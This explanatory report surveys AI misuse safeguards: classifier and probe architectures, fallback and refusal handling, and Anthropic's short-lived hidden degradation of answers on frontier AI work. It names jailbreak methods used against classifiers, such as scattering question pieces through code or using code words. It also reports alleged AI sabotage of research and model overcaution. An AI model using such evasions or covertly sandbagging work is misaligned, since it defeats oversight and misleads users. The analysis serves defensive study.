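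When a classifier checks an answer as the model writes it, users don't have to wait for the whole answer to be checked. But the system can't take back text that it has already sent, so a late stop may leave something useful on the screen. During Anthropic's tests, an error in the surrounding software also let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

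The first prototype was hard to jailbreak but refused too many ordinary requests. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers aimed at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. On a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the share of refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, which is a lot for protection in one field because the increase applies to answers on every topic.

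### Reading both sides and screening with a probe

Anthropic's next version addressed the extra computation the classifiers required and a flaw in the original design. Each of the two original classifiers saw only half of the exchange. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited this. Some scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and told the model to put them together. Others had the model use code words, such as food flavourings in place of chemical names, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request.

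The researchers replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request that led to it. Testers then found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt. But the cost rose by 50% because a larger model now had to monitor every answer.

To save compute, a less compute-intensive classifier screens all traffic first and passes anything suspicious to the stronger one. Because a flag at this stage triggers a second check rather than a refusal, the first classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users. In the first version, a small language model did the screening and passed on about 10% of traffic.

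The final version uses a probe instead. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, which the main model has to compute anyway in order to write its answer. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p*(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, to illustrate how much less computation a probe needs. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

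Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer is hard because the training data has one label for each whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns to weapons, that paragraph is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards a score of 50% for harmless text.

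Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Training then doesn't penalize the probe for scoring the opening as harmless, but does penalize it heavily for a confident false alarm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Leaving out either change made the probe worse at catching attacks.

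The probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of a separate language-model classifier than the mistakes of two such classifiers overlapped with each other. This is some evidence against the worry that stacked layers all fail for the same reasons, although the probe and the classifier learned from the same kind of data. The final system therefore combines their scores for every exchange that reaches the second stage, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the stronger classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would be a serious fault if it could refuse requests by itself.

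Anthropic ran the complete system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%. The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of live traffic refused |
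|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier on everything | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small language model first, then a stronger classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a stronger classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth of the computing needed to run the exchange classifier on everything. If the older design in this table used about as much computing as the 2025 system, the added computing would fall from 23.7% to less than 1%.

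The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 system's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The new architecture therefore accounts for little of the drop. Two of the designs in the table also refuse slightly less than the final one. These rates are averages over all Claude users, most of whom never ask about dangerous chemistry, so people who work in the restricted fields will encounter the filter far more often.

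### What a first stage saves

To illustrate where the savings come from with invented prices, suppose a strong classifier costs $2,000 per million requests, a small language model a third of that, and a probe $10.

| Arrangement | First stage | Strong classifier | Total per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier on everything | none | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Small language model first, 10% passed on | $667 | $200 | $867 |
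| Probe first, 5% passed on | $10 | $100 | $110 |

With the small language model in front, most of the money is spent screening harmless requests. The real system's first stage likewise took about 77% of the total cost. The probe almost eliminates that expense, so the total cost depends on how many requests it passes to the strong classifier. If it passes on 5% of requests, the system costs about one-eighteenth as much as using the strong classifier on everything. If it passes on 10%, the total would be $210.

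The saving comes with missed requests, because the strong classifier checks only what the probe flags. If the million requests include 200 harmful ones and the probe flags 190 of them, the system will miss 10 even if the strong classifier is perfect. The developer can make the probe more sensitive, but it will then flag more harmless requests for the strong classifier to check, which reduces the saving. A team that measures only the accuracy of its strong classifier will overestimate how well the whole system works.

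### The cyber filter in Fable 5

Anthropic used the same two-stage design for cybersecurity in Fable 5. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The decision to block depends on both results.

To train the classifiers, Anthropic collected cyber exchanges that broke its rules, then altered them to resemble the kinds of jailbreak that worried it most. It had automated attackers try to get past the classifiers, added their attacks to the data, and repeated the process. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse. This is a sensible response to the weakness that AgentHarm found in trained refusals.

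The timing of a filter matters more in a long task than with a single question about chemistry. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It flagged them after an average of 27 turns, each being one round of the model acting and seeing the result, so the stronger model had already worked on the task for some time. The delay is understandable because the early stages of an attack can look like ordinary programming, in which the model reads code, compiles it and runs tests.

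Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the filter fires consistently and the older model then takes over, so it did not publish separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The very high detection rate supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it, because an attacker could save any useful progress from the first 27 turns and continue with another model. Anthropic could have measured how much progress gets through by scoring Fable 5 with its filter running and no older model to take over.

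Another of Fable 5's new classifiers covers frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips or building systems for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. As with the biology block, Anthropic prioritized coverage over precision in all of the new classifiers so that it could launch sooner.

### Real-time monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI has taken a similar approach. In an earlier version of its biology safeguards, a fast classifier first decided only whether the content was about biology. If it was, a second classifier that used more compute took over. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of harm or a jailbreak. Recognising a topic is easier and doesn't require guessing what the user wants. However, a topic check also sends harmless biology questions, such as students' homework, to the second stage, and it can miss a question that an attacker has disguised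 as another subject.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added what it calls activation classifiers to two models, Sol and Terra. Like Anthropic's probes, they monitor the model's internal activity while it writes, and they can intervene before an unsafe answer is complete. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says the system pauses the answer while a separate check runs. OpenAI also scans certain conversations and blocks outputs that cross its safety boundaries, and it uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across several conversations.

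OpenAI justifies the combination by arguing that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, so an attacker who gets past one barrier still faces the others. This argument is convincing for a biological attack, where each stage needs different knowledge. It is weaker when a single answer, such as a working exploit for a widely used program, gives an attacker most of what they need.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the newest card, came out on 17 November. It gives real-time safeguards their own section, alongside safety training and jailbreak resistance, according to the contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). SecureBio's report confirms that GPT-6.2 Astra has biology classifiers that work separately from the model, so testers can switch off one layer and see what the other does. OpenAI had already done this with GPT-6 Astra, running its main jailbreak tests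 on the model alone and noting that the production classifiers would make an attack much harder.

Starting with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also monitors every outside use of the model that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model, whatever the user intended. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* that a model with advanced cyber skills could cause harm even without a malicious user. A filter that checks only whether the user has asked for something forbidden would not catch such harm.

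### Review after the answer

Developers detect some misuse only after the conversation has ended. A developer may discover a new kind of attack and want to know who has already used it, or learn that a filter was not running. Reviewing old conversations can't undo the harm, but the findings can help the developer close accounts and train better classifiers. The developer also has more time for each decision because no user is waiting.

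Anthropic had to rely on this kind of review after discovering that its biology filters had been off for a large number of contractors' conversations. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random test transcripts, and found a few dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

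There were too many transcripts to read in full, so the model narrowed them down to a number that a few people could read. But the staff read mainly the transcripts it had flagged, so their result depends on how much it missed. Reading a sample of unflagged transcripts would have helped to check that. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk of real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, so misuse was a practical possibility.

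A developer could also choose what to review through self-assessment, in which a model judges its own conversations. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* gives some reason to expect this to work. In its tests, asking general-purpose models whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised detection products. Models also sometimes answer requests that they recognise as harmful, so asking them afterwards may reveal some of these cases.

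Even a fairly low rate of false alarms would make self-assessment unsuitable for blocking. If it wrongly flagged a hypothetical 1% of harmless conversations, that would be 10,000 per million, while Anthropic's probe-based system refused only about 500 per million in total. False alarms are more acceptable when a flag leads to another automated check or moves a conversation up the queue for human review. Self-assessment also has a weakness that a separate classifier may avoid. If a user has persuaded the model that a dangerous request is harmless, the model may also misjudge the request when it assesses the conversation.

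## What the user gets when a request is flagged

When a classifier flags a request, the developer has to decide what to send back. The model can refuse without explanation, refuse and give a reason, or answer only the safe part of the question. The developer can also pass the request to a weaker model, with or without telling the user, or let the strong model answer but secretly make the answer worse, as Anthropic did with one kind of request for about two days in June 2026.

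| Response | What the user can infer | What an attacker learns | What happens to software that depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal without a reason | Something in the request was unacceptable | This wording fails | It gets no answer, and its developer has to guess why |
| Refusal with a reason | Which rule applied, and whether to reword or apply for access | Which filter to get around | It can handle each kind of refusal differently |
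| Partial answer | Some detail is missing, if the answer admits it | Roughly how much detail the model will give | It may treat an incomplete answer as complete |
| Open fallback | A weaker model answered | The filter reacted to this wording | It keeps running and can record the change of model |
| Silent fallback | Nothing, unless the drop in quality is obvious | Little from one answer, more from comparing many | Its results get worse for no visible reason |
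| Hidden weakening | Nothing, because a poor answer looks like an ordinary mistake | Little, unless the attacker can measure the quality of the answers | It may act on advice that the developer made worse on purpose |

Suppose a company's nightly program uses a model to review 500 code changes, and a filter flags 10 of them. If the model refuses those 10, the morning report is missing 10 reviews. If a weaker model reviews them and the staff are told which ones, the report has all 500 reviews and the staff can check those 10 again. If the switch is hidden, or the original model's answers are weakened without notice, the report still has 500 reviews, but the staff don't know that any need checking again.

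OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards a model for explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, so a person reading a partial answer can usually see that something is missing. Software that copies a block of code out of the same answer may not detect the omission.

Explaining why a request was flagged helps both honest users and attackers. Naming only the policy area is a sensible compromise, because it lets a biologist know which filter to ask about without showing an attacker which phrase triggered it. The policy area may not fully explain the response, though. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is stricter with users whom OpenAI has flagged, so the same question can get different responses on different accounts.

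### Fallback in the apps and the API

Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send flagged Fable 5 requests to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. At launch, that model was always Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic was sending dual-use biology requests to the newer Opus 5. For Fable 5.2, it sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5 and flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

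Businesses that use the API get no fallback unless they set one up. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a refusal in a fixed format. The refusal usually includes a short explanation for people and a category that software can read. Anthropic's developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, describes the format in detail.

| Category | What the request might do | Does Anthropic charge for a block before any output? |
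|---|---|---|
| cyber | Enable cyber harm, such as malware or exploits | No |
| bio | Enable biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Make the model reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Break another part of the usage policy | No |

The main model's own refusals arrive in the same format as classifier blocks. Anthropic explains in a billing guide that developers can tell from the category which classifier blocked a request.

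Anthropic charges for some blocked requests because it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It charges in the three categories where it had measured few false positives as of September. The charge is small for short requests. The sample refusal in the developer guide is for a 412-token request, which would cost about 0.4 cents at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, so an attacker could try 10,000 such requests for about $41. The charge matters more for attacks that use long prompts, since each 100,000-token prompt would cost $1. Legitimate users also pay the charge when a filter blocks their requests by mistake.

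Developers can ask the API to retry a refused request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, or they can choose up to three models themselves. The response names the model that answered and marks the point where one model took over. If the filter acts partway through an answer that the user is already reading, the text stays on the screen and the second model continues from it. If the API has not sent any text yet, the second model starts again without the first model's partial answer.

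These arrangements can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss:

- The API reports a refusal as a successful response, so a system that watches only for errors will not notice it.
- After a fallback, the API may send the rest of the conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. These later answers carry no handover marker, because no model has refused anything, so a developer has to find them in the usage record.
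- Opus models cannot read the reasoning that Fable 5 has already done, so the API drops it when one of them takes over.
- If the fallback model has reached its own usage limit, the user gets the original refusal.
- A program that starts further model calls has to set up fallback for each of them separately.

Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert for any gap between the two. This is good advice because even an announced fallback can go unnoticed if the software doesn't pass the announcement on.

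### The hidden restriction of June 2026

Fable 5 launched with a fourth new restriction that did not use fallback. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines and systems that spread training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

Anthropic originally wrote in the Fable 5 system card that, unlike the other new restrictions, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". It would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)", or similar methods. Anthropic has since rewritten this part of the system card, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original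 wording.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. For example, the developer's servers could add an instruction to keep the answer general. The user would still see the original question.

A steering vector changes the model's activations. Researchers often find one by recording the average activations for two contrasting sets of text, such as detailed and vague technical answers, and subtracting one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, which the developer adds to the activations *h* while the model writes:

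*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength of the effect. At zero the model behaves normally, and a larger value pushes its answers further towards one of the two kinds of text.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a common version, called low-rank adaptation, the developer adds the product of two small tables of numbers, *B* and *A*, to a large table of weights, *W*:

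*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. If *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000, training would adjust only 16,000 numbers. A developer could train these extra weights to produce less useful answers and switch them on only for flagged requests.

Some news reports described the restriction as a silent switch to another model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users when their* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* gave a similar account. The original card rules out such a switch. A user whose request goes silently to Opus 4.8 still gets that model's normal answer, whereas under the hidden restriction the user got an answer from Fable 5 after Anthropic had deliberately interfered with it.

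The difference also matters for safety testing, because Opus 4.8 had its own tests and system card, whereas a model with a steering vector or extra weights is not quite the model Anthropic tested for general release. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since the first version of the card had a footnote on the alignment of models with these safeguards.

Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had a much larger share of their requests affected. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers, the restriction would affect 30% of their requests. If they sent ten times as many requests as the average organisation, it would affect 3%.

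### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gave in the card was safety. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but some developers would ignore a written ban, so Anthropic also wanted a technical barrier.

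After the restriction drew criticism, a spokesperson added a national security reason, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The spokesperson said that the United States and its allies lead in advanced AI chips and in the software that gets the most out of them, and that Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

This second reason applies more to chip design than to the rest of the list. It is a weak reason to hinder an American university building a training pipeline. Anthropic also couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so the restriction applied to both allies and adversaries.

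Both reasons may be sincere, but they also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because they justify giving its competitors worse help. Outsiders therefore needed more evidence than a paragraph in a system card.

### The reaction and the reversal

Anthropic disclosed the restriction on page 13 of a 319-page document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on launch day. Ready runs a small travel app and had trained the model that ranks its search results. Many ordinary software companies now train models like this, and Anthropic had given examples of frontier development without clearly defining what counted. If Claude gave bad advice about the ranking model, Ready could not tell whether Claude had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or the hidden restriction had taken effect.

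Other critics objected to the secrecy, the restriction itself or both. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted several of them:

- Nathan Lambert, who researches openly available models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way, and described Anthropic as anti-science.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
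- Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research, so AI would keep advancing while power became more concentrated.
- Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would also hinder people who use AI to study diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

Howard's objection also applies to an openly announced restriction. If the danger is the overall pace of AI development, hindering everyone except a leading developer does little to reduce it. Anthropic said its concern was narrower and focused on developers with weaker safeguards. Its argument therefore depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies it would slow down, which those companies would dispute.

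On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic backed down and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that API users would get a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson apologised, telling Goldman "We made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The change dealt only with the secrecy. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusal entirely. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the original decision a serious mistake and noted that Anthropic had fixed it within 48 hours.

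Anthropic recorded the change in the card's changelog on 11 June. According to the entry, the company had updated how the safeguards behaved and rewritten the descriptions of them throughout the card. It listed four edits:

- The section on new safeguards now described a fallback to an Opus model.
- The footnote on the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards was gone, as no longer relevant.
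- A one-word deletion reflected that this restriction no longer differed in kind from the others.
- The section on model welfare now made clear that its concerns applied to the earlier version.

The changelog is more than many companies would provide, but it omits the most important fact, that the first version of the restriction was hidden. The rewritten section on safeguards also omits the estimate of 0.03% of traffic. Readers can learn from the current card that Anthropic changed the restriction, but they need an outside copy of the old text to understand why people were angry.

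### The case for hiding a restriction

Willison also preserved Anthropic's explanation for the original choice. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, so the company could launch quickly with very few false positives.

The argument for hiding the filter has some merit. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the reworded versions of a forbidden question. If the filter is visible, an attacker who automatically sends 500 versions will get about five answers and know that those got past it. If the filter is hidden, the attacker will get 500 answers and have to work out which ones are good. The developer can then use a smaller safety margin because attackers can't easily find the filter's boundary.

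The argument is much weaker for frontier AI development than it might be for other fields. A bad answer about building a weapon could be hard and dangerous to check, but an engineer can often check an answer about training a model by running the code and measuring how fast the model trains or how well it performs. Anyone who had read page 13 knew to look for weakened answers, and the well-funded laboratories that Anthropic most wanted to slow down are the best equipped to find them. They could run the same tests on several accounts and compare Fable 5 with other models. Small developers like Ready, whom Anthropic had no particular reason to hinder, would have found this much harder.

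A visible restriction also lets the public find the developer's mistakes. The day after the launch, a reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and saw the app switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. If Anthropic had hidden the biology filter, the reporter might have seen only a disappointing answer and concluded that the model was bad at biology.

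Users who know that a developer deliberately makes some answers worse, but aren't told which ones, have a reason to doubt all of them. The 0.03% estimate offers some reassurance about answers overall, but it doesn't help them decide whether to trust a particular answer about a training pipeline.

Lambert went further in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, arguing that a model which becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned. Whether or not "misaligned" is the right word, the restriction would have made real misalignment harder to detect. Anthropic's own list of risks includes its models undermining research at other AI developers. If a laboratory noticed that Claude kept giving it subtly bad advice, it would have had to work out whether the model was acting on its own or Anthropic had weakened it on purpose.

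Lambert also asked why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for requests in other fields. Anthropic did essentially this a day later. The speed of the change suggests that a visible version was feasible at launch, although it may have blocked a larger number of harmless requests.

### Effects on research measurements

Critics also worried that hidden weakening would prevent academics from benchmarking the model properly. Outsiders use benchmarks to find out what a model can do, including how much it could speed up AI research. If the developer secretly weakens the model on AI research tasks, the results will understate its abilities, and researchers won't know which scores to discard.

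Anthropic's own results show why a record of fallbacks is useful. On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and that Opus 4.8 finished them. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did equally well on all other attempts, the 3.7-point difference came entirely from the attempts Opus 4.8 finished, and the average loss on those would be about 18 points.

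That is much more than the overall gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% when it did the whole test itself. Part of the difference may be chance, or the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard for Opus 4.8. Taking over halfway through a task may also be harder than doing it from the start. Without the record of fallbacks, a researcher would see only that Fable 5 was slightly worse than Mythos 5 and could not investigate these explanations.

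Evaluation software can now keep this record automatically. A tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lets researchers choose a fallback model for Fable 5. If no model answers, the tool records the refusal and its category, if there is one. Researchers can then report results with and without the affected tasks. They couldn't do this with a hidden restriction, because the weakened answers would look like any others.

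### The model's view of the first version

As part of its work on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally, Anthropic also considered how the hidden restriction might affect the model itself. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, and copies of Mythos 5 in use showed what Anthropic called apparent distress. The company then tracked signs of distress in the model's text and internal activations, and found no more of them in the version it launched than in the model without these safeguards.

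Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised concerns about how the company was developing the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that it had resolved the central concerns by launch, but did not say what they were. Mythos 5 preferred the later version with visible fallback, though it still expressed some concerns about it.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these interviews. Anthropic conducted them, published no details of the objections, and noted elsewhere in the card that Mythos 5's answers repeatedly included requests not to take its self-reports at face value. The failures in the prototypes are more informative because they don't depend on the model having feelings. They show that trying to make a model slightly worse at one kind of task can disrupt its reasoning in ways the developer did not intend.

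### The restriction since June

The API guide still lists requests for help with competing AI models as a reason for refusal, and says that harmless machine learning work can also trigger a refusal. But the guide names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, not the newest model, Fable 5.2. The product page for Fable 5.2 mentions safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but none for frontier AI development. It isn't clear from these two pages whether the visible filter still runs on Fable 5.2.

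Anthropic has, however, restricted Fable 5.2 through training. In late November, Pietro Schirano, who says he once worked for Anthropic as a contract engineer, claimed that Claude models try to sabotage AI research "at every stage". Edwin Wee Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is responding to users. But *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. He gave the example of work on kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently.

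Anthropic said some of the other complaints arose because the model had been too cautious. It also said it had removed the undisclosed safeguards in June (Levytam, 2026, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*).

A limit built in during training avoids some of the problems of the June restriction. Every user of Fable 5.2 gets the same model, so a benchmark correctly measures what the public can use. No classifier has to decide which requests count as frontier development. But Anthropic can't switch the limit off for trusted users without building a second version of the model. Users also get no notice when the limit affects an answer, because Anthropic's servers never flag the request. Someone who gets poor kernel code from Fable 5.2 is in much the same position as Ready was in June, except that Anthropic has said it limited this skill.

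The public evidence for deliberate sabotage is weak. Schirano said that Claude admits to a "mistake" when challenged, but Drew Breunig, the founder of a software company, pointed out that models often apologise whether or not they have done anything wrong. His comment is quoted in Barlark's *Anthropic Insists Claude Is Not Sabotaging Work, Merely Enforcing Its Own Rules* (2026), an article written by an AI model. Breunig also said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the leading edge of AI. The June episode probably contributed to this, because users now know that the company was once willing to weaken answers secretly.

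A controlled comparison would be more informative than asking the model. Researchers could give Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 the same kernel tasks, other AI research tasks, and equally difficult programming tasks from unrelated fields. Graders would then judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If Fable 5.2 did worse than Fable 5.1 only on kernels and closely related work, that would fit Anthropic's account. If it did worse across AI research but not in other programming, that account would leave some of the decline unexplained.

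## Limiting who can use the unrestricted model

Anthropic limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training, but it left the model's cybersecurity and biology skills in place and restricted who may use them. With this approach, the developer keeps a configuration with fewer restrictions, decides who qualifies for it, verifies applicants, monitors their use, and protects the weights from theft.

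A developer can easily keep a second configuration when the restrictions are classifiers outside the model, as they are with Fable and Mythos. Mythos is only roughly "unrestricted", because each access programme relaxes the filters in one field. A security firm with access to Mythos is still subject to the biology filters and the full usage policy.

OpenAI published an example of how GPT-5.5 responds to the same request with and without trusted access. The request was for a demonstration exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, software that many websites use. By default, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat and pointed the user to the access programme, or declined to write the exploit and offered defensive help such as a version scanner. For a user with trusted access, it built a vulnerable test server and wrote code to attack it.

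### Project Glasswing

Selective access began on a small scale. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it manually vetted the users it exempted from its weapons classifiers, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how it protected information. Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, restricted access to a whole model. Anthropic did not plan to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, and offered it to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

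Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended the project on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. By then the early partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

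A week later, Fable 5 was available to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The partners had about nine weeks with a Mythos-class model before the public got a filtered one. The value of that head start depends on how fast they could fix flaws. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them.

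### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic replaced this arrangement on 6 October with an expanded version of its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had offered a single level of access to certain Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 and has three tiers, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
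|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
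| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The lowest tier includes incident response and malware analysis, which Anthropic's July list of cyber tasks classified as benign use. Professionals who do this work every day may still need verification to keep the filters from interrupting them.

Individual applicants need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must supply their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Red Team Access must also show that they do red-team work. A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. An in-house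 team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

Applicants must also secure their accounts, because anyone who hijacks one gets the same access. Red Team Access requires logins that resist phishing, devices controlled by the organisation, and background checks. From 15 December, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant logins and will no longer accept API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach the model. Applicants attest to these controls themselves, so Anthropic partly relies on their honesty. It can enforce other controls in software. For example, an organisation that exceeds its seat limit on Anthropic's API platform loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

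An approved company could give all its customers access to the unrestricted model. By default, approval therefore covers only internal work, and a company that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service. In one permitted arrangement, the company's staff run the model and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

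Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that are already exempt from this requirement for Fable or Mythos can stay exempt for internal use, which leaves Anthropic with less data to review. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities in every tier, and can withdraw access if it sees violations. In 2025, the company was already cutting off people who consistently tried to jailbreak Claude, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

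Monitoring approved users raises the dual-use problem again. The commands in an authorised penetration test can look much like those in a real break-in, and the client's permission may appear nowhere in the conversation. Anthropic could more easily catch someone who asks for help with extortion than an approved tester who adds a target that nobody authorised.

### Access for biologists

Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic promised access for vetted users with specific beneficial purposes. By September it had enrolled the first participants and planned to open the programme to more life scientists, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Participants get Mythos with filters designed for professional research and development, so they can do work that Fable sends to an Opus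 model. Other safeguards still apply. Anthropic says the programme now also covers Opus and Sonnet models.

OpenAI limits its life science research programme to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls and what they intend to do, and then allows its models to give them more detailed answers in dual-use areas.

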